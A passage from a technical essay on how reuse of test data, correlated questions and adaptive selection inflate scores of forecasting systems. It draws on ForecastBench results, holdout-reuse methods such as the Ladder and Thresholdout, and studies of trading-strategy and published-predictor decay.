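where s is the standard deviation of the error on a single question. The part in square brackets is the design effect. It is 1 when questions in a cluster are unrelated, and m when they always move together, in which case each cluster is worth only one question.

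With clusters of 10 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The noise grows by a factor of 1.92, the square root of the design effect. In the earlier Brier example, the best of 100 equally good versions gained about 0.008 by luck on 200 questions. With these clusters it gains about 0.016, because the 200 questions hold only as much information as 54 independent ones. Keeping the average gain below 0.005 takes about 2,000 questions instead of 540.

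A paired comparison cancels the luck that the versions share, so correlation across questions matters here only in the differences between the versions' errors. An election affects the comparison only if some versions leaned towards the winner more than others did.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors that account for clusters with ones that ignore them. On MGSM, which poses each of 250 school maths problems in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On two reading tests, it was about three times as large for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and only 1.1 times as large for RACE-H. These figures are for single models' scores rather than differences between versions, and translated maths problems may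 resemble each other more than questions about one election do.

Even a small correlation matters when a whole period forms one cluster. If any two questions from the period have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect for 1,000 questions is about 11, so they are worth about 91 independent ones. However many questions the period supplies, they can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 100 here. In the coin example the correlation is 1/9, so an endless series of flips after one hidden coin is worth nine independent flips.

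Qiu (2026) tested the formula on real results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark contains many variants of each maths problem template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between draws. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The measured ratio was about 3.5, compared with 2.8 predicted by the textbook formula. A version that accounted for drawing from a limited pool of templates predicted the measured ratio almost exactly. Coding tasks from the same project were much less alike. Drawing 40 tasks from two software projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation by only about a quarter.

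Qiu also found that resampling fails when there are very few clusters. Intervals made by resampling whole software projects should have contained the true score 95% of the time. They contained it 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when the tasks came from one, because scores from a single project contain no information about how much projects differ.

Resampling tests for choosing among versions have the same limit. A developer can account for luck shared within clusters of related questions by resampling whole clusters rather than single questions. But if all the questions come from one period, resampling can't show how the versions would have ranked in another. Qiu's remedy is to estimate the differences between clusters from earlier results. A developer of forecasters could do this by measuring how much the gap between two versions varied over earlier rounds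 of questions.

### Murphy's forecaster on two question sets

Murphy tested a system called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster on two sets of questions from ForecastBench. The system searches the web for up to ten steps. After each step, a language model updates a written summary that contains a probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. Five separate runs produce the final forecast.

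One set has a forecast date of 26 October 2025 and the other of 9 November 2025. Each contains 100 questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and 100 about data series such as share prices and temperatures. Murphy reports a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √BS), where BS is the Brier score. A constant 50% forecast scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The baseline for the market questions is the crowd's probability, which the system also sees.

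The system scored 0.1 points below the crowd on the October market questions and 5.1 points above it on the November ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the combined lead of 2.3 points. A developer who had tested only on the November questions might have reported a substantial improvement over the crowd, which the October questions would not have shown.

A few questions could produce that swing. The November gap corresponds to a difference of about 0.016 in the Brier score, or 1.6 in total squared error over 100 questions. Two questions would be enough if the crowd was 90% sure of the wrong answer on both and the system was almost sure of the right one. Most market questions resolved as no (14% and 11% resolved as yes), so a few surprises can largely determine the result.

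The evidence for an edge is stronger on the data questions, where the system beat a baseline built from past frequencies by 5.7 points in October and 3.2 in November, both significant. But these questions are also more closely related. Most had several resolution dates, so the 200 questions yielded 591 outcomes, and the significance tests treated each outcome as a separate unit. Murphy acknowledges that the tests do not account for dependence between resolution dates. The temperature questions all concern French weather stations, whose readings have an average correlation of 0.93. Much of that correlation reflects the seasons, which a good forecaster already knows about, but one cold week can still decide many of these questions at once.

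Some questions appear on both dates, so the two sets contain only 355 distinct questions out of 400. For questions that resolve after 90 days, the two periods also overlap by 76 days.

Murphy fitted some of the system's settings on these same questions, including a calibration step that rescales the final probabilities, with an extra adjustment for each source of questions. Murphy calibrated each forecast with a model fitted to the other forecasts, but those could include the same question at another date, so Murphy warns that the results may be optimistic. Murphy also used cross-validation on these questions to choose the rule for combining the five runs, though the resulting rule was a plain average of log-odds.

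Other choices were less formal. For temperatures, Murphy tried several simple statistical models and kept the best one. Its reported score comes from these two sets. For share prices and economic series, Murphy set the weights by hand after what the paper calls "informal experimentation". One analysis pools 12 configurations that ran on all 400 questions. Murphy did not adjust the significance tests for multiple comparisons. This tuning may have raised the scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the market swing, because the same configuration produced both results.

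Murphy later ran the system on 14 forecast dates from March 2025 to April 2026, with 23,150 resolved outcomes. Its average Brier Index was about 69, down from about 72 on the two original sets, mainly because the market questions in those sets were 6.5 points easier. Murphy expects the easier questions to have helped rival systems equally. The longer run is therefore a better estimate of the system's absolute score, but it does not establish whether the system beats the crowd.

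### Testing on later periods

Several designs reduce these problems by testing on periods later than the ones used for development. Each uses up questions, waiting time or both. To compare how much they use, suppose a developer asks 100 questions on the first day of every month for a year, and each question takes three months to resolve.

In walk-forward testing, the developer chooses a version using the questions resolved so far, tests it on the next batch, then moves forward and repeats. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits the trader Robert Pardo with pioneering the method. In a typical example, *The GT-Score* (2026), Sheppert chose trading rules using four years of prices, tested them on the next two, and moved forward one year at a time, which gave nine tests between 2014 and 2024. But neighbouring test periods overlapped by a year, so the nine tests covered only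 about five separate two-year periods.

Walk-forward testing measures a procedure for choosing versions rather than any one version, since the version that wins in July may differ from the one that wins in December. It protects against overfitting only if the developer runs it once. A developer who tries a hundred procedures on the same months and reports the best one is again picking the best of a hundred noisy scores.

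Splitting questions by forecast date does not fully separate the data used to choose a version from the data used to test it, because outcomes arrive later than forecasts. In the example, a question from 1 May resolves at the end of July, so a developer choosing a version for the July test could not have known its answer, and the question has to be left out. Removing questions whose outcome periods overlap the test is called purging. An embargo adds a further gap, usually after the test period, to prevent more gradual influence between neighbouring dates. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025) recommends an embargo for language models that predict share returns, because commentary published after an event can reveal its outcome.

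*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) shows what can happen without these gaps. Li generated 3,000 days of random returns, which no method could forecast with real skill. The model predicted the total return over the next 20 days by copying the return that followed the most similar day in its training data. When Li divided the days at random into five parts and tested on each in turn, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.32, because the most similar day was often a close neighbour whose 20-day return covered mostly the same days. When the parts were unbroken stretches of time, the correlation fell to 0.004.

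A developer who wants more tests from the same data can use combinatorial purged cross-validation. This divides the record into blocks, tests on every choice of a fixed number of blocks, and trains on the rest after purging. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used ten blocks and tested on eight at a time. Each of the 45 resulting combinations leaves only two blocks for training, and the tests can be joined into 36 complete histories. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* cites a 2024 comparison by Arian and colleagues in which this method was better at limiting overfitting, although walk-forward testing remains the industry standard.

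The method works poorly with slow questions. If the developer in the example uses two-month blocks and tests on March–April and September–October together, purging removes all the remaining months of the year. The 36 histories in the portfolio study also contain no new events, because they rearrange the same ten blocks. Another problem, which an embargo cannot fully fix, is that some training data come from after the test period. Li points out that a model trained on later data has already been exposed to the conditions it is tested in, unlike a model in real use.

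The developer can also hold back a final period and score only the chosen version on it, once development is over. Selection then cannot inflate the score, though the score still depends partly on the luck of that period.

| Design | Questions for choosing | Questions tested | Questions left out | Last score available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed period, October–December | 700 | 300 | 200 | end of February |
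| Walk-forward, July–December | 400 at first, 900 for the last test | 600 | 200 at each step | end of February |
| Purged test on June, with a one-month embargo | 600 | 100 | 500 | end of February |
| Four separate periods, starting in January, April, July and October | 0 | 400 | 800 | end of December |

Li proves that this trade-off is unavoidable for designs that always choose before they test. The share of the data available for the earliest choice and the share tested cannot total more than 100%, and purging lowers that limit. Of the 1,200 questions in the example, the sealed period leaves 700 for the earliest choice and tests 300, while walk-forward testing leaves 400 and tests 600, with 200 purged in each case. Li adds that testing more months favours simple versions, because the earliest choices then rest on less data and complex versions usually need more before they do well.

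These designs require no waiting if the year has already passed and nobody has used its questions. But four separate three-month periods require a language model whose knowledge cutoff is at least a year old, and the usual window after the cutoff is only a few months. Developers can fit in more periods by using questions that resolve within a week or two, but Paleka and colleagues warn that skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to longer ones.

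### How many questions a sealed test needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a given improvement:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω²/δ²

Here ω is the standard deviation of the difference between two systems' scores on a single question, and δ is the improvement the developer wants to detect. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when the systems are equally good, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of size δ.

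In the Brier example, the paired difference on 1,810 questions had a standard error of 0.0015, which makes ω about 0.065. Detecting an improvement of 0.005 takes about 1,300 independent questions. If the questions come in clusters of 10, with a correlation of 0.3 between questions in the same cluster, it takes 3.7 times as many, about 4,900.

ForecastBench publishes 500 questions every two weeks, and Murphy found that about 300 of them had resolved after roughly five months. At that rate, collecting 4,900 resolved questions would take 17 rounds, or about seven months of new questions, plus another five months for the last ones to resolve. By then the developer would probably have moved to a newer language model. Detecting an improvement of 0.009 would take only about 1,500 clustered questions, or five rounds, so sealed tests are much more practical for large improvements than for the small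 ones that prompt edits tend to produce.

Collecting all the questions at once would save time but may not work. If questions from the same period have a correlation of even 0.01 beyond what their clusters explain, that period can't provide more information than 100 independent questions, however many questions it has, and detecting an improvement of 0.005 would take at least 13 periods.

### Why training on events teaches facts about the period

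Shared outcomes also cause problems when developers train a model on resolved questions, rather than only choosing between prompts. Suppose several training questions ask whether a central bank will cut interest rates that spring, and the answers are all yes. The model may become better at weighing economic evidence. It may also learn that this central bank was cutting rates that spring, which will help it with questions about mortgages, share prices and elections in the same months.

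Paleka and colleagues describe this as a flaw in the training task. If a model trains on events in order, its weights contain information about all the earlier events by the time it reaches the next one, so it is no longer forecasting from its original knowledge cutoff. A question meant to require looking six months ahead may require looking only a few days beyond the last training example.

Sorting the questions by date prevents the model from learning the answers to later questions before it sees earlier ones. But the model then practises mainly on short-range forecasts, because it has always just seen the events leading up to each question. Paleka and colleagues would prefer a method that penalises memorising what happened while still rewarding better forecasting, but they do not offer one.

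The model may learn things about the period that are true and useful for a while. A forecaster in real use should know that interest rates are falling, for example. But a developer who tests the trained model on other questions from the same months would be wrong to treat the whole improvement as general skill. Setting the test's forecast date after all the training questions have resolved removes the direct advantage, because any system with a search tool can then look up the same facts. The model can still have habits that suited the period, such as always expecting further rate cuts, so the developer also needs to test it on later periods in which the trend has changed.

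## When each new version depends on earlier scores

The calculations for the best of N versions do not cover adaptive reuse, which can inflate the final score much more. A developer who has seen earlier scores can combine many versions that scored well partly by chance into a new one, instead of only picking the luckiest.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how someone with no skill can exploit a machine learning competition. The organiser withholds the correct answers and returns a score for each list of answers that a contestant submits. The contestant then takes three steps:

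1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. Submit a final list that gives each question the majority answer among the kept lists.

Suppose there are five questions and the contestant keeps three lists of answers. One list is right on questions 1, 2 and 3, another on 1, 2 and 4, and the third on 3, 4 and 5. The majority answer is right on the first four questions, so the final list scores 80%, although each of the three lists scored 60%.

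That example is a lucky one, but the method also works on average. A list that scored above 50% is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given question, and a vote among many such lists adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 questions, the kept lists average only 51.3%. The expected results are roughly as follows:

| Random lists submitted | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote | Majority vote on new questions |
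|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

If the contestant turned the last vote into forecasts of 71% and 29%, the Brier score would be about 0.206 on the reused questions. On new questions it would be about 0.294, which is worse than always answering 50%.

Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The leaderboard showed a large improvement, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%. Coarser scores offer little protection, because in theory the attack still works if every reported score is wrong by up to 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points with 4,000 labels.

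Only the final list depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to overfit badly. Developers can make the same mistake without meaning to, for example by testing fifty small changes to a scaffold one at a time and then combining all those that seemed to help. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who works this way in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst had 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases (cases set aside for testing) and 10,000 variables that were pure noise, and built a classifier from 500 variables that correlated with the outcome in the same direction in both sets. It scored over 63% on the holdout cases, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data.

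### How fast the error can grow

If a developer fixes k versions in advance and tests them on n independent cases, the largest gap between a measured score and the true one grows like √((log k)/n). If the developer uses earlier scores to choose each new version, the gap can grow like √(k/n). Increasing k from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.4 and the second by 10.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues started the formal study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). They point out that when the developer sees exact average scores, the amount of data needed can rise in proportion to the number of adaptive tests. In the worst case, reusing one large test set is no better than splitting it into pieces and using each piece once.

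One remedy is to add random noise to the scores. The method comes from differential privacy, a standard under which changing any one case in the data barely changes the probability of any result. An analyst who sees only these noisy scores cannot learn much about how luck affected particular cases. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) established the best known error bound for this approach, which is about k^(1/4)/√n for k tests on n cases. Going from 100 tests to 10,000 therefore multiplies the error by 3.2. Beyond roughly n² tests, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient method can keep every score accurate against an analyst who is trying to overfit.

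### The reusable holdout

The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues turns this idea into a practical procedure, Thresholdout. The developer can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout data only through a program. For each version, the program does the following:

1. It compares the version's score on the training data with its score on the holdout data.
2. If the gap is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score.
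3. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with some noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.

The program stops answering when the budget reaches zero. A version that does equally well on both sets reveals almost nothing about the holdout data, so the developer can test very many such versions. In the simulation with pure noise, a threshold of 4 percentage points prevented the overfitting.

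The formal guarantee needs far more data than any set of forecasting questions can provide. The proof requires about 55 million holdout cases for 100 tests with a budget of ten and an error of at most 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those settings for direct use, and their simulation used much looser ones. But a threshold of 4 points is also too coarse to show a developer whether a new prompt improved the Brier score by 0.005.

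### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt get a better guarantee by promising less. A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best version so far, so their algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a version clearly beats that one. The organiser sets a step size η, and for each new version the Ladder does the following:

1. It calculates the version's average error on the test data.
2. If this error is lower than the last reported one by more than η, it reports the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
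3. Otherwise it repeats the last reported error.

Suppose the step is 0.01 and five successive versions have Brier scores of 0.250, 0.246, 0.238, 0.233 and 0.226. The Ladder reports 0.25, 0.25, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.23. The developer doesn't learn that the second version scored slightly better than the first, and so cannot build on a difference that may be luck.

Errors lie between 0 and 1 and each improvement must exceed η, so the Ladder can report at most about 1/η improvements, however many versions the developer submits. Blum and Hardt prove that for k tests on n questions, its error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 1,000 questions, going from 100 tests to 10,000 raises this expression by only 12%. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as much data, instead of the four times needed with a square root.

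η is hard to choose in advance, so the Ladder also has a version without it. This version requires an improvement of at least one standard error in a paired comparison with the best submission so far. In a replay of 1,785 submissions from a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, the rankings hardly changed. The Ladder therefore did little harm to honest contestants, though that competition had shown little overfitting.

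Contestants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem would presumably arise if a developer ran twenty AI agents, each with its own Ladder, and let them share results.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why reuse often does little harm, because analysts who check only whether their latest version scores well above the previous best are in effect already following the algorithm. Developers of forecasters often look at much more. Wilson's prompt search, for instance, gave a language model the reasoning behind each prompt's worst forecasts, which can reveal far more about particular questions than an average score.

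### Counting what the scores can reveal

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a bound that depends on how much information about the test data can reach the final version. Suppose this information must be one of M messages, and the developer decides before seeing the data what the messages are and which final version each would lead to. Then at most M final versions are possible.

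For a single version chosen without the test data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an unlucky score. If errors lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the measured average differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to any of M versions is at most M times as large. Setting that total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

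With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible final version has a measured error within ε of its true error. The message's description length is log₂ M bits, so ε² grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits.

To keep M small, Bertran and colleagues use a Ladder that returns only one bit, indicating whether the new version beat the best one so far by any margin. In their example, an AI research agent has 5,000 validation cases and may test up to 50 models, but the search stops early after seven improvements.

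The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to beat. The model at the j-th improvement therefore depends only on which of the other 49 tests produced the remaining j − 1 improvements, which gives "49 choose j − 1" possibilities. For all seven margins to hold at once with 95% confidence, Bertran and colleagues split the 5% chance of error equally, giving each margin δ = 0.05/7 ≈ 0.0071.

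The first improvement has one possible message, so its margin is √(ln(2/0.0071)/10,000) = √(5.63/10,000), or 2.4 percentage points. The seventh has 13,983,816 possible messages, which raises the logarithm to 22.1 and the margin to 4.7 percentage points.

| Improvement | Possible messages | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
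| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

If the agent saw exact scores instead, each test could return any of 5,001 values, and the same argument over 50 tests would give a margin of about 20.5 points. One-bit feedback gives a much tighter guarantee, and in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues it did not make the agents' models any worse. The bound holds only if the developer sets both limits before starting, rather than choosing them afterwards to get a smaller margin.

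The guarantee is much less useful for typical forecasting tests. With 200 questions instead of 5,000, the margins are five times as large. They become 0.12 to 0.24 on the Brier scale, where perfect forecasts score 0 and a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25. Even with 1,810 questions, the margins are 0.04 to 0.08, several times the gains developers look for. A bound that used the small variance of paired differences would be tighter. If a normal approximation held that far into the tail, the margins on 1,810 questions would be roughly 0.004 to 0.009.

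The count also assumes that the developer learns about the test outcomes only from the feedback. In pastcasting, the outcomes are public, so a developer who remembers that an election was close or that a ceasefire collapsed can write that knowledge into a prompt without running any tests. Bertran and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models that memorised validation data during training.

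### Why practice may be milder than the worst case

The worst-case rates apply to an analyst who uses every score as effectively as possible to overfit. When researchers built new test sets for old image benchmarks, they found much less overfitting than those rates allow. Theorists have proposed several explanations, and all of them can be partly true.

One thing that limits overfitting to a reused test set is that people test similar models. Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. This similarity makes the effective number of trials smaller than the raw count. Under the standard bound, a researcher can measure the accuracy of 257,397 models fixed in advance to within 1 percentage point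 on 50,000 images. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many, or 100 million under a stronger assumption about how the models' mistakes overlap.

Similarity between models is less reassuring when each model is chosen based on earlier scores. An exact score on 50,000 images can take 50,001 values, so two scores could in principle lead an analyst to any of about 2.5 billion different third models. Similarity helps only if most of those models would resemble one another, which seems plausible for small edits to one prompt but not for an agent that rewrites its whole method.

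Another explanation applies to tasks with many possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the number of tests needed to reach a given score inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and their best attack on its 50,000 test images gained only about 3 percentage points with 5,000 tests. On 50,000 yes-or-no questions, a majority vote over 5,000 random lists would gain about 7 points. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet attack started from an accurate model, which left fewer uncertain cases to exploit. Most forecasting questions, however, have two possible answers, which is the worst case in this theory.

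Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider limits on the analyst instead. Some analysts gradually forget old results, and others settle on an approach early and respond less and less to new ones. If either tendency is strong enough, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, though for analysts who settle early the proof also requires noise in the scores. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, object that nobody can really test whether researchers forget in this way. The explanation also seems weaker for AI agents, which can log every earlier score and reread the log before each new attempt.

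Arora and Zhang argue that successful models generalise because they have short descriptions. They imagine an expert referee who knows everything discovered before the test set was created and nothing discovered since. The description length of a model is the number of bits the referee would need to reproduce its results. A short instruction such as "train with momentum 0.9" is enough for a technique that was already standard, but a technique invented later needs a full explanation, since researchers may have adopted it because it did well on that test set.

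By this count, describing the image model ResNet-152 takes 426 bits if the referee already knows AlexNet, an earlier model, and 729 bits otherwise. Its measured error on 50,000 ImageNet images was 4.49%, and the bound puts its true error below 7.39% with the shorter description and below 8.49% with the longer one. These limits are useful for a model with tens of millions of parameters, since counting every parameter towards the description length would give no guarantee.

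Like this referee, a language model tested on events after its knowledge cutoff has broad knowledge but has not seen the outcomes. Only the instructions that the developer chose using test scores should therefore count towards the description. Even these can be too long for the margin to be useful. At one bit per character, the rate that Arora and Zhang use for English, a 2,000-character prompt takes 2,000 bits, and with 200 questions the margin would exceed 1. The developer would need to show that a far shorter prompt does equally well.

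### When the questions are not independent

Arora and Zhang note that for one-time events such as movements in stock prices, nobody can collect a fresh test set from the same conditions. Theoretical guarantees would be most valuable for such events, but this is also where their main assumption is least plausible. All the bounds above assume that test cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as does recent work such as *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026). Forecasting questions violate this assumption because one event can settle many questions and because the world changes between earlier and later questions.

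Part of the description-length argument still holds. Dwork and colleagues prove that choosing among M messages raises the chance of a misleading score by at most a factor of M, whatever process generated the data. But Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, because it assumes that the luck of individual questions averages out.

The earlier coin example shows how badly it can fail. The gambler who always forecasts 2/3 has a true average Brier score of 0.278, but over any long run of flips the measured score will be close to either 0.222 or 0.333, depending on the hidden coin. With 5,000 flips, the measured score is almost certain to be off by more than 0.05, even though the gambler tested only one version, once. Hoeffding's inequality would put the chance of that at less than one in ten billion.

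When the dependence is weaker, a developer can roughly estimate its effect by replacing n with the equivalent number of independent cases. If every pair of the 5,000 cases had a correlation of 0.01, they would provide about as much information as 98 independent cases. The margins in the one-bit example would then range from 17 to 34 percentage points instead of 2.4 to 4.7. This correction may still be too small when much of the shared luck comes from a single large event such as an election.

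The original margins can still be valid for a narrower claim. Once the hidden coin has landed, the later flips are independent of each other. Similarly, if a developer draws the test set at random from a large pool of questions about one period, the margins apply to the version's average score on that pool, but not to its score in another period.

To extend the guarantee to other periods, a developer would have to replace Hoeffding's inequality with evidence about how often a fixed version's score in one period misrepresents its long-run skill. That rate is multiplied by the number of possible messages, so it must be very low. At the second improvement in the one-bit example, there are 49 possible messages, so the rate can be at most about one in 6,900. At the seventh, the limit is about one in two billion. Developers with only a handful of past periods cannot establish that the rate is even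 as low as one in a hundred.

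## What happened when old scores were checked on fresh data

Worst-case theory does not establish how much reuse inflates scores in practice, but researchers can measure this by taking systems chosen on old data and scoring them on new data. In finance, scores usually fall a lot in these checks, often by half or more. In machine learning, scores also tend to fall on new test sets, but the best models usually stay the best.

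### Trading strategies before and after launch

Quantopian was a website where users wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past prices. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later results for each. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

That number partly reflects the short follow-up. Over six months, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.4 (1/√0.5) in an annualized Sharpe ratio. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing them exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in the ratios measured over six months.

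Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of its backtest results. This is better evidence of overfitting, because luck in the later period should not depend on how often the user had backtested. But users chose how much to test, and those who tested heavily may have written different kinds of algorithms, so the link does not prove that overfitting caused the shortfall.

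Investment banks use backtests to sell rule-based trading strategies, often called alternative beta. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests of 215 such strategies with their results after launch. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 after launch. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that only 18 of the strategies did better after launch than in their backtests, while 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio after launch.

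The financial crisis of 2008–09 explains little of this decline. When Suhonen and colleagues used only the three years on either side of each launch, which avoided the crisis, the median decline shrank from 72% to 62%. The decline was 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest ones. Selection could produce that pattern, because a complex strategy has more settings to adjust and so gives its developer more versions to choose from.

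The backtests covered 10.7 years on average, long enough for luck to move a Sharpe ratio with a standard deviation of about 0.31. The fall from 1.20 to 0.31 is 0.89, or about 2.9 standard deviations. For selection alone to produce a fall that large, the banks would need to have picked each strategy from about 300 equally good, independent versions, according to the formula for the best of N equal versions. The backtests do not show how many versions the banks tried.

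*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) covers 1,726 strategies that ten institutions sold to large investors between 2009 and 2025. Liu rescaled every strategy's returns to a volatility of 10% a year. The average return was 4.1% in the 12 months before launch and 1.0% in the 12 months after it. Returns fell from 6.5% to 2.1% for commodity strategies and from 1.9% to 1.1% for interest-rate strategies, though the interest-rate decline may be due to chance.

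Liu attributes much of the decline to the timing of launches. Strategies of the same type tend to do well together, and sellers tend to launch them after a good run. Liu sorted the strategies into five groups by how well their type had done in the year before launch, compared with its long-run average. After launch, returns rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the group with the weakest run and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two groups with the strongest runs. A bank can therefore overstate a strategy's prospects through its choice of launch date, even if it never tuned the strategy.

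Liu's formal tests are less convincing. A strategy that returned one percentage point more than another in the year before launch returned, on average, 0.137 points more in the year after. When Liu measured later returns relative to similar strategies, the figure fell to 0.034. Liu takes this as evidence that the backtests mostly captured shared market conditions. But Liu rescaled the later returns to equal volatility only in the first calculation, so part of the drop may come from the change in units. In another regression, a positive coefficient means, by Liu's own definitions, that strategies launched after a strong run lost less ground to similar strategies, but Liu interprets it as meaning they lost more.

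### Published predictors of share returns

Academic papers allow a cleaner test because each has a known sample period and publication date. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2017) rebuilt 97 published predictors of share returns. A predictor is a company characteristic, such as a recent price rise, that separates shares with higher later returns from those with lower ones. For most predictors, McLean and Pontiff bought the fifth of shares that the original study favoured and bet against the opposite fifth.

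These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month during the original studies' samples, which averaged about 27 years. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, a gap of nearly five years, and 58% lower after publication.

If a predictor looked good only by luck, its advantage should vanish as soon as the original sample ends. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selection and similar biases. The true effect may be smaller, because some investors probably traded on early drafts and reduced the returns before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the published papers. To support this explanation, they show that returns after publication were lower for predictors that investors could trade cheaply.

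The 26% limit has a standard error of around 10 percentage points (Chen and Zimmermann 2022, *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*), so publication bias could account for anywhere from none to 46% of the original returns. The limit could also be too low if referees rejected papers whose predictors had visibly failed since the sample ended.

Chen and Zimmermann get a more precise estimate from the strength of the original results. They treat each predictor's t-statistic, its average return divided by the standard error, as a true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true values of all the ideas that researchers tried have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The best estimate of a predictor's true value is then

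true value ≈ t × s²/(1 + s²)

Of the 207 predictors that Chen and Zimmermann reproduced, 74 had a t-statistic above 4, which a worthless idea would reach about once in 16,000 attempts. If s were zero, every published result would be luck, and most t-statistics would lie just above 2, the usual threshold for publication. The results instead fit an s of about 3, so luck makes up about 10% of a typical published result. A t-statistic of 3, for example, shrinks to 2.7. More elaborate models from three research teams put luck's share at 10% to 15%.

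The timing of the decline also suggests that most of it is real change. In Chen and Zimmermann's data, returns were about 25% lower three years after the original samples ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. One month's return barely predicts the next, so any decline caused by luck running out should show up within months. Chen and Zimmermann attribute about 12 percentage points of the 50% decline to publication bias and the other 38 to a real fall in expected returns.

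Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, also defend the published research. They confirmed 82% of the predictors they examined, and got the same rate when they extended the data to 93 countries. An earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang had confirmed only 35% of its predictors. Most of the difference comes from how Jensen and colleagues built their portfolios and from adjusting returns for exposure to the whole market. They also excluded predictors that the original papers had not found significant.

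Jensen and colleagues point out that returns should fall somewhat even for a real predictor, because the best estimate of its true return lies between zero and the measured return. The decline was a little larger than their model predicts. They leave open whether competition between investors or data mining caused the rest.

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found stronger signs of overfitting. They rebuilt 72 predictors and followed the 60 whose original performance they could roughly reproduce. Sharpe ratios fell by 43% after publication. They then looked for features, known in advance, that predicted which Sharpe ratios would fall most.

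The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in declines, with newer predictors losing more. Later researchers may have mined the data harder, or investors may now copy published ideas faster. Signs of overfitting, such as formulas with many steps and results that depended heavily on a few shares or observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily investors could trade on a predictor explained almost nothing more, which is hard to reconcile with McLean and Pontiff's account. The low estimates of publication bias can still be right, because fragile predictors can lose more than robust ones even if luck accounts for little of the average return.

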